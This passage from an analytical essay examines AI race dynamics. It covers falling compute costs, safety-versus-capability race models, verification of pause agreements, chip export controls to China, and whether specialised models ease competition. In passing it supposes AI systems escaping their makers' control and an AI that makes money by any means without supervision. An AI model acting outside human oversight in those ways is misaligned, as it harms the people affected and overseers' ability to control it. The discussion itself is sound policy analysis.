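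ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

By then the same improvements have made the leader's original budget go ten times as far. If the leader has also increased its spending by 3.5 times a year, it can train a model with nearly 140 times the effective compute of the one that its follower has just matched. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.)

Current rates make catching up much quicker. If algorithms improve tenfold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold, the cost of a given capability falls about 15-fold a year. The other rows of the table use the low and high ends of Epoch AI's range for algorithmic improvement.

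| Fall in cost each year | Wait with a tenth of the leader's budget | Wait with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 15 times | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 75 times | 6 months | 13 months |

Followers' budgets grow as well. If both sides increase their training compute fivefold and improve their algorithms tenfold each year, their effective compute grows fiftyfold a year. A country with a seventh of its rival's compute, roughly China's position relative to the United States, would then be about six months behind (ln 7 / ln 50 of a year). That is close to the measured gaps between Chinese and American models. It's only a rough check, because it assumes Chinese developers use equally good methods and devote the same share of their compute to training.

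Faster progress shortens the follower's lag but leaves the leader with seven times as much compute. If a freeze on chips stopped both sides from adding compute and only algorithms improved, the lag would grow from six months to ten.

Followers also depend on leaders for some of their efficiency. Much of the measured progress may come from better training data, including data generated by stronger models. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. But someone had to train the larger model first. Developers may therefore be able to copy an existing capability much faster than better algorithms help anyone reach a new one.

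### Why the largest investors stay ahead

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect lets more people train a model to a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets everyone get a better model for the same money. Large investors therefore reach new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

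Suppose a capability would cost $3 billion to reach today, and three developers can spend $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million. If costs fall threefold a year, they reach it after about 1, 3 and 5 years. If costs fall fifteenfold a year, they reach it after about 5, 15 and 25 months. The richest developer is first either way, but the faster fall in costs shortens its monopoly from about two years to about ten months.

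This matters most for dangerous capabilities. Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to discover these first, which gives them a chance to prepare defences before others catch up. For instance, a developer could use a model that is good at hacking to find and fix security flaws. A shorter monopoly leaves less time for this, and in some fields, such as biological weapons, even a better model may not provide a good defence.

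Followers can catch up completely if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one is worth very little. If AGI reaches a similar ceiling for most work, efficiency gains will reduce the first-mover advantage. But Pilz and colleagues warn that a small lead can bring outsized rewards when the goal is to beat an opponent, as in financial trading or a lawsuit. War is similar. They also point out that better models can make a market larger for everyone, so this kind of competition between AI models need not be zero-sum for the companies that sell them.

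*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides evidence for both loosening and tightening. It compares the scores of 809 language models from late 2022 to early 2025 with the compute used to train them. Greater compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, where the best model's compute grew by a factor of about 5,000. Shared improvements in algorithms were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Efficiency mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50.

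These results may understate how much efficiency matters now, because the data end before most of the improvement from reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning also needs compute, so the developers with the most chips still have an advantage.

Better algorithms may even widen large developers' advantage. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. Together, all the improvements it tested cut the computation needed to reach the performance of a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ operations by a factor of about 8. At the scale of a large training run in 2023, the switch to transformers alone would cut the computation needed by a factor of 352. The second figure is extrapolated from much smaller experiments. If it is roughly right, small developers gain less than large ones from some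 of the most important advances.

### When cheaper compute makes AI safer

A developer that can buy more compute for the same money might use it to make its AI safer, more capable, or both. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which each developer buys compute and divides it between safety and performance:

performance = constant × (compute for performance)^β

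safety = constant × (compute for safety)^α / performance^θ

A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. Its chance of not causing a disaster is safety/(1 + safety). θ, the most important quantity, measures how much harder an AI is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

If all developers are alike, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely when θ is greater than α/β and less likely when θ is smaller. Suppose a developer doubles the compute it uses for both capability and safety research. Its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ), which is below 1 when θ is greater than α/β because the harm from a more capable AI then outweighs the benefit of more safety research.

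Suppose there are two developers, either of which could cause a disaster. Let α and β both be 0.5, and let the harm of a disaster to each developer equal the value of winning. The table shows what happens when the price of compute halves.

| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute spent on safety | 25% → 23% | 33% → 37% |
| Chance of disaster | 9.3% → 8.3% | 9.3% → 10.0% |

When compute gets cheaper, the share of it that developers devote to safety is a poor guide to the risk. If θ is 1.5, they devote a larger share to safety, but the risk still rises because their systems are more capable. If θ is 0.5, they devote a smaller share and the risk falls.

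In this model, better algorithms can be worse for safety than cheaper chips, because cheaper chips lower the cost of both safety and performance research, while a better training algorithm may help only with performance. If new algorithms doubled the performance each developer got from its compute, the chance of disaster in the θ = 0.5 example would rise from 9.3 to 11.5 percent. Algorithms that also made AI more useful for safety research could offset this increase.

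Jensen and colleagues also ask which developer a government or cloud company should help. A large enough discount for a single developer makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can barely compete and it has room to be careful. A smaller discount can increase the risk. The result also depends on the winner getting a fixed prize. A developer that wanted a more powerful AI for its own sake would keep spending on performance even after its rivals fell behind.

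If capability makes safety much harder to achieve, a moderate discount does less harm when it goes to the more productive developer, because a wider gap relieves the pressure on the leader. In some cases, no discount is better. Helping the more careful developer doesn't reliably make the race safer. If developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often safer to help the less careful one, because that developer is under less pressure once it is ahead and the more careful one won't cut its safety as much to keep up.

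Jensen and colleagues tested these claims numerically on many combinations of values but did not prove them. Researchers also have far less evidence about how safety improves with compute than about how performance does, so nobody knows whether θ is above or below α/β for frontier AI.

### What efficiency does to an agreement

Efficiency affects the chances of an agreement in four ways, and only one clearly helps.

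| Effect of better efficiency | Consequence for rivals | Restraint becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's monopoly is shorter | Being first is worth less | Easier |
| More developers can enter | An agreement needs more members | Harder |
| Everyone advances faster | Cheating is more likely to succeed before anyone responds | Harder |
| A given capability takes fewer chips | Inspectors have to watch smaller sites | Harder |

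A shorter monopoly helps only if the leader can't use it to do something irreversible. If a few months are enough for an intelligence explosion, the leader may never lose its advantage, even if rivals can later build its original model cheaply.

Efficiency lets many developers copy older models, but few of them can afford to compete at the frontier. The new entrants may therefore matter less than they seem to for an agreement about who builds AGI, where the largest investors are still the most important members. An agreement to keep dangerous models out of everyone's hands would have to cover many more developers.

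Faster progress is a bigger problem because it can make cheating worthwhile. In the earlier example with a rival that takes a year to respond, if AGI's monthly chance of arriving rose from 5 to 10 percent, the expected gain from cheating would rise from 7.4 to about 11.5, which is more than the shared danger of 10.

More efficient algorithms also weaken any limit based on compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead, a 90-day training run that takes 32,000 H100s today would take about 320 in two years, using less than half a megawatt. Inspectors can look for a 45-megawatt data centre from space, but they have little hope of finding one that uses a hundredth of the power.

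Governments could respond by lowering the limit each year, but they would then have to monitor more and more ordinary computing. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require restrictions on research as well. Such restrictions would be harder to enforce than limits on chips. However, few people can currently advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret project unnoticed. Monitoring these researchers would no longer be enough if AI could do the research.

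Barnett also explains why it is easier to stop developers from training a dangerous model than to contain one afterwards. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few.

Inspectors have some hope if the largest efficiency gains work only at large scale, because a secret project with a few hundred chips would then get much less from new algorithms than the calculation above assumes. But a developer who could distil an existing model might not need a large training run.

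### Pausing while the chips pile up

An agreement can also become fragile even if nobody breaks it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a leader and a follower that agree to stop making AI more capable, with the United States and China as possible examples. The follower is six months behind. At first, about 81 percent of its progress comes from learning from the leader. It has less to learn as it catches up, so it would take 12 months to draw level with a leader that had stopped.

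During the pause, both countries continue to add chips, which Gan assumes doubles their compute every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute. If the follower begins cheating a year into the pause, it catches up in 8.6 months, but if it begins after two years, it catches up in 5.7 months. The gap between the two countries' AI systems hasn't changed, but the leader has less than half as long to discover the cheating and respond.

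More thorough inspections can make up for the lost time until they cost more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months, or after 11 if compute doubles every three months. Halving the cost of inspections would extend the agreement to about 32 months. If both sides promised to do the same amount of safety research, the agreement would last about 25 months because keeping it would be more valuable.

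These dates depend on invented payoffs, and Gan's assumed growth in compute is faster than the current growth in chip sales. Gan also assumes that falling behind for a while is very harmful. In the same example, a follower that cheated throughout a three-year pause would pass the leader, but once the leader resumed, it would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts. If only the final result mattered, the follower would gain little from cheating.

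The general problem seems real, though. An agreement to pause would last longer if it also limited new chips. The limit would be expensive for the companies that make and use chips, but easier to check than a ban on better algorithms.

### A scarce chip is worth fighting over

A chip shortage slows the leader too, and it gives governments a resource they can count. Barnett notes that the few factories making advanced chips also get their equipment and memory from a handful of suppliers. Ownership of the chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

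The same concentration makes chips a tempting target. If AGI requires many chips, a country can improve its odds by buying them before its rival does, cutting off its rival's supply, or threatening the factories. Many of the factories are in Taiwan, which China claims. Barnett adds that governments may stockpile chips if they expect a future ban, which would make the ban harder to enforce.

The most worrying precedent is from the summer of 1941, when the United States cut off oil exports to Japan, which bought most of its oil from American companies. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December as it moved to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. The comparison is imperfect, because chips keep working for years and a country that loses access to new ones won't soon run out of compute. But Japan's decision shows that a country may choose a dangerous war rather than accept a decline in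 its position.

So scarcity favours restraint only when it affects both sides and neither expects to escape it by force. An agreed limit on chips could meet that condition, unlike a limit that one side imposes on the other.

### What export controls have achieved

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), it later tried to extend the controls to the parameters of the most advanced closed models, under a framework that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. The latest chip rule, issued on 16 November 2026, covers Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries' data centres, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

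After four years of export controls, Chinese developers are still within months of the frontier. But nobody knows how close they would be without the controls, and some restricted chips have got through. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If they were all H100s, there would be about a million of them, compared with a world total equivalent to just over 15 million H100s at the start of 2026. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) attributes this to inefficient enforcement and a lack of resources.

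Newer restrictions may be having more effect. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, report that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, describes a forecast that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. That forecast also reflects a crackdown on distillation, so chips would not be the only cause.

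Many people argue that the export controls have backfired by teaching Chinese developers to do more with less computing power. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, chips that Nvidia made to comply with earlier American rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies, which found no evidence that the controls had hindered innovation and found that the affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents.

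This evidence is weaker than it looks. A company that loses its suppliers may have to spend more on research just to replace them, and what holds for semiconductor companies may not hold for AI developers. Every developer also benefits from using less compute, with or without export controls. In the data that Mertens and colleagues analysed, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, while Microsoft got about 60 times as much. That comparison uses a single test and favours companies that train small models on data from larger models, but it gives little sign that scarcity had made DeepSeek unusually efficient by early 2025.

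US chip controls have probably given China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports experts' view that tighter restrictions reduce access in the short term but add to Beijing's incentive to develop advanced semiconductors. If China succeeds, Washington will lose its ability to slow China down and some of its ability to count China's chips.

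For now, a larger lead could let the United States slow down more safely. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12. Further restrictions would have a smaller effect. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would extend the 12 months to 13.5, and halving how fast it learns from the leader would extend them to about 15.

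Washington would still have to use that extra time for safety, but so far it has presented the controls as a way to win. China has little reason to accept a permanent disadvantage in exchange for an American promise to be careful. It might be more interested in an offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, but each chip sold to China would leave the United States less time to respond if China cheated.

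## Would smaller, specialised models take the pressure off?

A country that is short of chips can still build useful AI that needs very few of them. Forecasting the weather, translating documents and checking invoices are valuable and don't require AGI. If tools for jobs like these supplied most of AI's benefits, a country could reach AGI second, or never, and lose much less than the race models assume.

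Competition to build specialised tools has no single winner, because a company that falls behind in translation can still lead in drug design. One country's gain also needn't be another's loss, since good weather forecasts in one don't make the other's worse. A system that does one job probably has fewer ways to escape its makers' control than one that can plan and act in any field, so the shared danger may be smaller.

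### Small models and specialised models

Small and specialised models are different things, though people often mention them together. A small model has few parameters, while a specialised model is built for one task or field.

| | General-purpose | Specialised |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters | xLAM-2-8B, which has 8 billion and operates software tools |
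| **Large** | Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion | ESM3, a protein model with up to 98 billion |

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chipmaker Nvidia, defines a language model as small if it fits on a common consumer device and answers one user quickly enough to be practical. In 2025, this included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

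Only specialisation, not smaller size, affects whether the race has one finish line. Small general models keep improving. According to the Nvidia paper, the SmolLM2 models, which have at most 1.7 billion parameters, match 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier. If this continued, AGI might one day be a small model, which would make it easier to copy but no less valuable.

### How a small model learns from a large one

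Distillation, which followers can use to copy a leader's model, is also a common way to make small models. A small "student" learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". In the original method, the student learns from the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Training reduces

loss = −Σ *p* ln *q*

where *p* is the teacher's probability for a token, *q* is the student's, and the sum covers all the tokens. Suppose the teacher completes a weather report with "rain" 70 percent of the time, "snow" 25 percent and "sleet" 5 percent. A student with the same probabilities has a loss of 0.75, the lowest possible. A student that gives them 90, 5 and 5 percent has a loss of 0.97, even though it also puts rain first. An ordinary training text would contain only one of the three words, so a student would need many similar texts to learn how likely the others were.

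Companies that sell access to a model usually reveal its answers but not its full probabilities, so outsiders have to train on the text alone. This can still work well. DeepSeek trained several small models on text from its large R1 model, and the Nvidia paper reports that the 7-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

DeepSeek's own results are more mixed. Distillation made the small model excellent at competition mathematics, but not a better model overall. It solved about 55 percent of problems from an American mathematics competition, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4o and 16 percent for Claude. On graduate-level science questions, however, it scored 49 percent, about the same as GPT-4o and well below Claude's 65 percent.

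The Nvidia paper describes how a business can use the same technique to replace the large model in an agent, which is software that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as search engines and databases. The business records the agent's requests and the large model's answers, removes private information, and sorts the requests into recurring tasks. It then trains a small model for each task. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough, and the training takes only a few hours on one chip.

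### Services instead of one AGI

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, made the most detailed argument for specialised AI. He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, defines a service as a system that produces bounded results for a task, using bounded resources and time. A superhuman translator, for example, might need to know a lot about history and chemistry, but its job would end when it finished translating the text.

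Some of these services would develop new ones, and together they could eventually do everything people want from AGI. Drexler called this arrangement Comprehensive AI Services. He thought it would leave developers with little incentive to build a risky agent that could rewrite itself. In a later update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he applied the same framework to large language models.

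A related proposal is to build "tool AI" in place of AGI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in 2012. A tool such as Google Maps suggests a route and leaves the decision to the driver, whereas an agent acts on its own conclusions. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that nobody should build AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and that governments should enforce limits to prevent it. Aguirre's proposal needs an agreement, whereas Drexler's could succeed without one because it is mainly about what developers will want to build.

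The writer Gwern Branwen objected in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools, because a system that waits for a person to approve every step is slower and less useful. Drexler partly agrees, writing that in markets and on battlefields, quick reactions can make it worthwhile to give AI control of tactics despite the risks. He sees much less pressure to hand over strategic decisions, since people have time to evaluate advice about them. The Nvidia paper cites a survey in which more than half of large IT companies were already using agents in 2025.

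Drexler's proposal does more to reduce the danger of AGI than it does to reduce the advantage of being first. He expects AI services that automate AI research to be the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. No single system would have to improve itself, but a company whose research services improved fastest could gain a lead in every other service at once. He also warns that advanced services could help malicious people and make dangerous AGI agents easier to build.

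### What small models can replace

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for every token it processes. A model with 70 to 175 billion parameters therefore needs 10 to 25 times as much computing as one with 7 billion, so the Nvidia paper's estimate that the smaller model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run is plausible. But many large models now use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, only about five times as many as the 7-billion-parameter model.

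*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends that agents use small models by default and large ones only for the hardest cases, such as complex reasoning, safety-critical judgement and work with very long documents. This could save businesses a lot of money, but the companies with the best general models could still collect most of the revenue, even if small models handled most requests. For example, if an agent moves 80 percent of its requests from a large model to small ones that cost a twentieth as much, and all the requests are of similar length, its total bill falls by 76 percent, but five-sixths of what remains still goes to the large model.

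Reliability matters as well. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete a 20-step task only 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds 82 percent of the time. A business that loses money on every failure may be willing to pay for a better model. The need for reliability favours large models on unfamiliar tasks, but a small model trained on thousands of examples of the same step may be more reliable at that step.

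In 2025, businesses mostly hadn't switched to small models. The Nvidia paper acknowledges that most agents relied on large general models in the cloud. It attributes this to the money companies had already invested in infrastructure for large models, the use of general tests to judge small ones, and a lack of publicity for small models. It also concedes that large models may be cheaper to provide than they look, because a company that serves many customers can keep its chips busy. Convenience is another likely reason, since a large model can start a new task immediately, while a specialised one needs examples first.

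The evidence for small models is also obviously biased. Nvidia made several of the models its paper praises, and many of the comparisons are with large models that were already old or have since become so.

### A hurricane forecaster and a protein designer

The clearest recent success for a specialised model is in hurricane forecasting. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center. Up to 6 September 2026, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than any other publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Its five-day forecasts beat the center's official ones by as much as 30 percent.

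When Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models first predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that the hurricane would hit the western Florida Panhandle.

The model was only about as good as the official forecasts at predicting a storm's strength, and Lowry found that a system combining several models did better. Its predictions can also jump from one run to the next, whereas human forecasters change theirs gradually because officials need a steady forecast to decide whom to evacuate. The center has used the model since 2025, but people still issue the official forecast, so the model is a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

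General models have also begun to design proteins, which had been a job for specialised models. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that the company's models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 percent) bound to their targets, according to the Chinese-language 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

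| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Small binding proteins, tested in a laboratory | 10.9% | RFdiffusion: 19% |
| Proteins built around a fixed structure | 43.7% | RFdiffusion: 27.8% |
| Proteins with a chosen overall shape | 18.9% | Proteina: 17.1% |
| Fitting small molecules to proteins | 93% | DiffDock-L: 50% |

Only the first row comes from experiments on real proteins, and its comparison is unfair because RFdiffusion's 19 percent comes from an earlier paper with a different set of targets. The choice of target matters a great deal. The Japanese-language oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports that 18 of GPT-6.2's 35 successes were with one target and only one was with another. The remaining rows are computer tests, and the models may have seen some of the answers in training. The 43.7 percent is the score of an internal OpenAI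 model, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on that test.

OpenAI's models were still weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, a task on which specialised models excel. Specialised models are also improving. *RFD4-Proteina*, from the Institute for Protein Design and NVIDIA, presents a new one for designing proteins and other biological molecules, so a general model that beats RFdiffusion has not necessarily beaten the best specialised model.

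The two cases may differ because the models learn from different kinds of data. Weather records are mostly numbers on a grid, and a language model's training text contains few of these. But much of what scientists know about proteins is in papers and code. If this explains the difference, specialised models will last longest in fields whose data look least like text.

The cases also show that a narrow tool can be easy to share without being safe. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced that the company was making its hurricane model open source, which helps people in a storm's path and threatens nobody. A protein-design tool can help develop medicines, but it might also help someone design a toxin, which could do great harm even if the tool stayed under human control.

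### Why the race could continue anyway

Many small models exist only because somebody trained a large one. A small model that only learns to imitate a large one seldom becomes much better than it, so further progress in these distilled tools may require further progress at the frontier. But the large model only has to be good at the tool's job, and it needn't be the newest. Developers who have downloaded a strong open-weight model can keep distilling tools from it for years, even if nobody trains a better one. Some specialised models, such as those that learn from weather records, don't need a large model to imitate.

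The objection that general models keep absorbing specialised tasks is harder to answer. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, which are general models that developers adapt to many tasks. According to the post, the report gives the impression of a world in which developers train a separate model from scratch for each task. Many specialised models are now built from a general model instead. For example, OpenAI made its protein model GPT-4b micro by further training a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, according to a passage quoted in the discussion thread *Accelerating life sciences research*. The GPT-6 results go further, since the general model can do some of the specialised work without being turned into a specialised model.

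Defenders of specialisation can reply that general models will use specialised tools instead of replacing them, as in OpenAI's laboratory test. There is little reason to have a general model work out a protein's structure slowly and expensively when a specialised model can do it better and for less. This is a good reason to expect specialised models to survive, but it does little to ease the race. If a general model directs all the tools, the company with the best general model may get more out of each one.

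A market for narrow tools also doesn't stop anyone from pursuing AGI. Google DeepMind makes the best hurricane model and is also a leading competitor in the race. Sales of specialised tools could help pay for AGI research. Drexler answers that once services can do nearly everything, an AGI agent would add too little to be worth the risk.

Even if that is true for society as a whole, it may be false for whoever owns the agent. An investor might gain enormously from an AI that could make money by any means without supervision, even if most of that money came from other investors. Pilz and colleagues warned that a small lead can bring large rewards in a contest against an opponent. Only one competitor needs to decide that AGI is worth the danger.

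### What the tools would have to replace

Specialised tools reduce the first-mover advantage only if they replace something AGI would otherwise give the winner. In the earlier example from Abraham and colleagues' model, the first country to build AGI gets 100 and the second gets 20, so coming first is worth 80. If both countries also have tools worth 50, they get 150 and 70, and coming first is still worth 80.

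Suppose instead that the tools already provide a fraction *f* of that advantage to both countries. A country then gains by accelerating alone only if

0.2 × 80 × (1 − *f*) > *c*

If the shared danger *c* is 10 and the tools replace more than 37.5 percent of the advantage, neither country would want to break an agreement to hold back.

Useful tools also give both countries more to lose. If rushing to AGI brings a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would destroy tools worth 50 to each country, *c* rises from 10 to 15. The tools would then have to replace only a little over 6 percent of the advantage. Even so, each country would race if it was sure that its rival would.

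Specialised models can take the pressure off only if both countries have access to them. Google could give away a hurricane model because it loses little when others use it, but a government with a tool for finding hidden submarines would keep it secret. Chip controls that stopped a rival from running useful specialised models could even make the rival want AGI more, if it believed AGI was its only way to catch up.

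An agreement could help by limiting general models while leaving most specialised tools alone. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, an earlier weather model, on 32 chips in about four weeks, using at most about 2 × 10²² operations. The threshold in California's AI law is nearly 5,000 times higher. Governments could therefore limit the largest training runs without giving up better forecasts. Distilled language models would be harder to limit this way, because a student model can acquire dangerous abilities from its teacher with very little computing.

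AI research is the most important exception. An AI that only did AI research would be a specialised tool, but it could still start an intelligence explosion. To take the pressure off, rivals would have to share this tool or limit its use. A limit would be hard to enforce, because much of AI research is programming, and the same model can write code for a weather forecast or for the next generation of AI.
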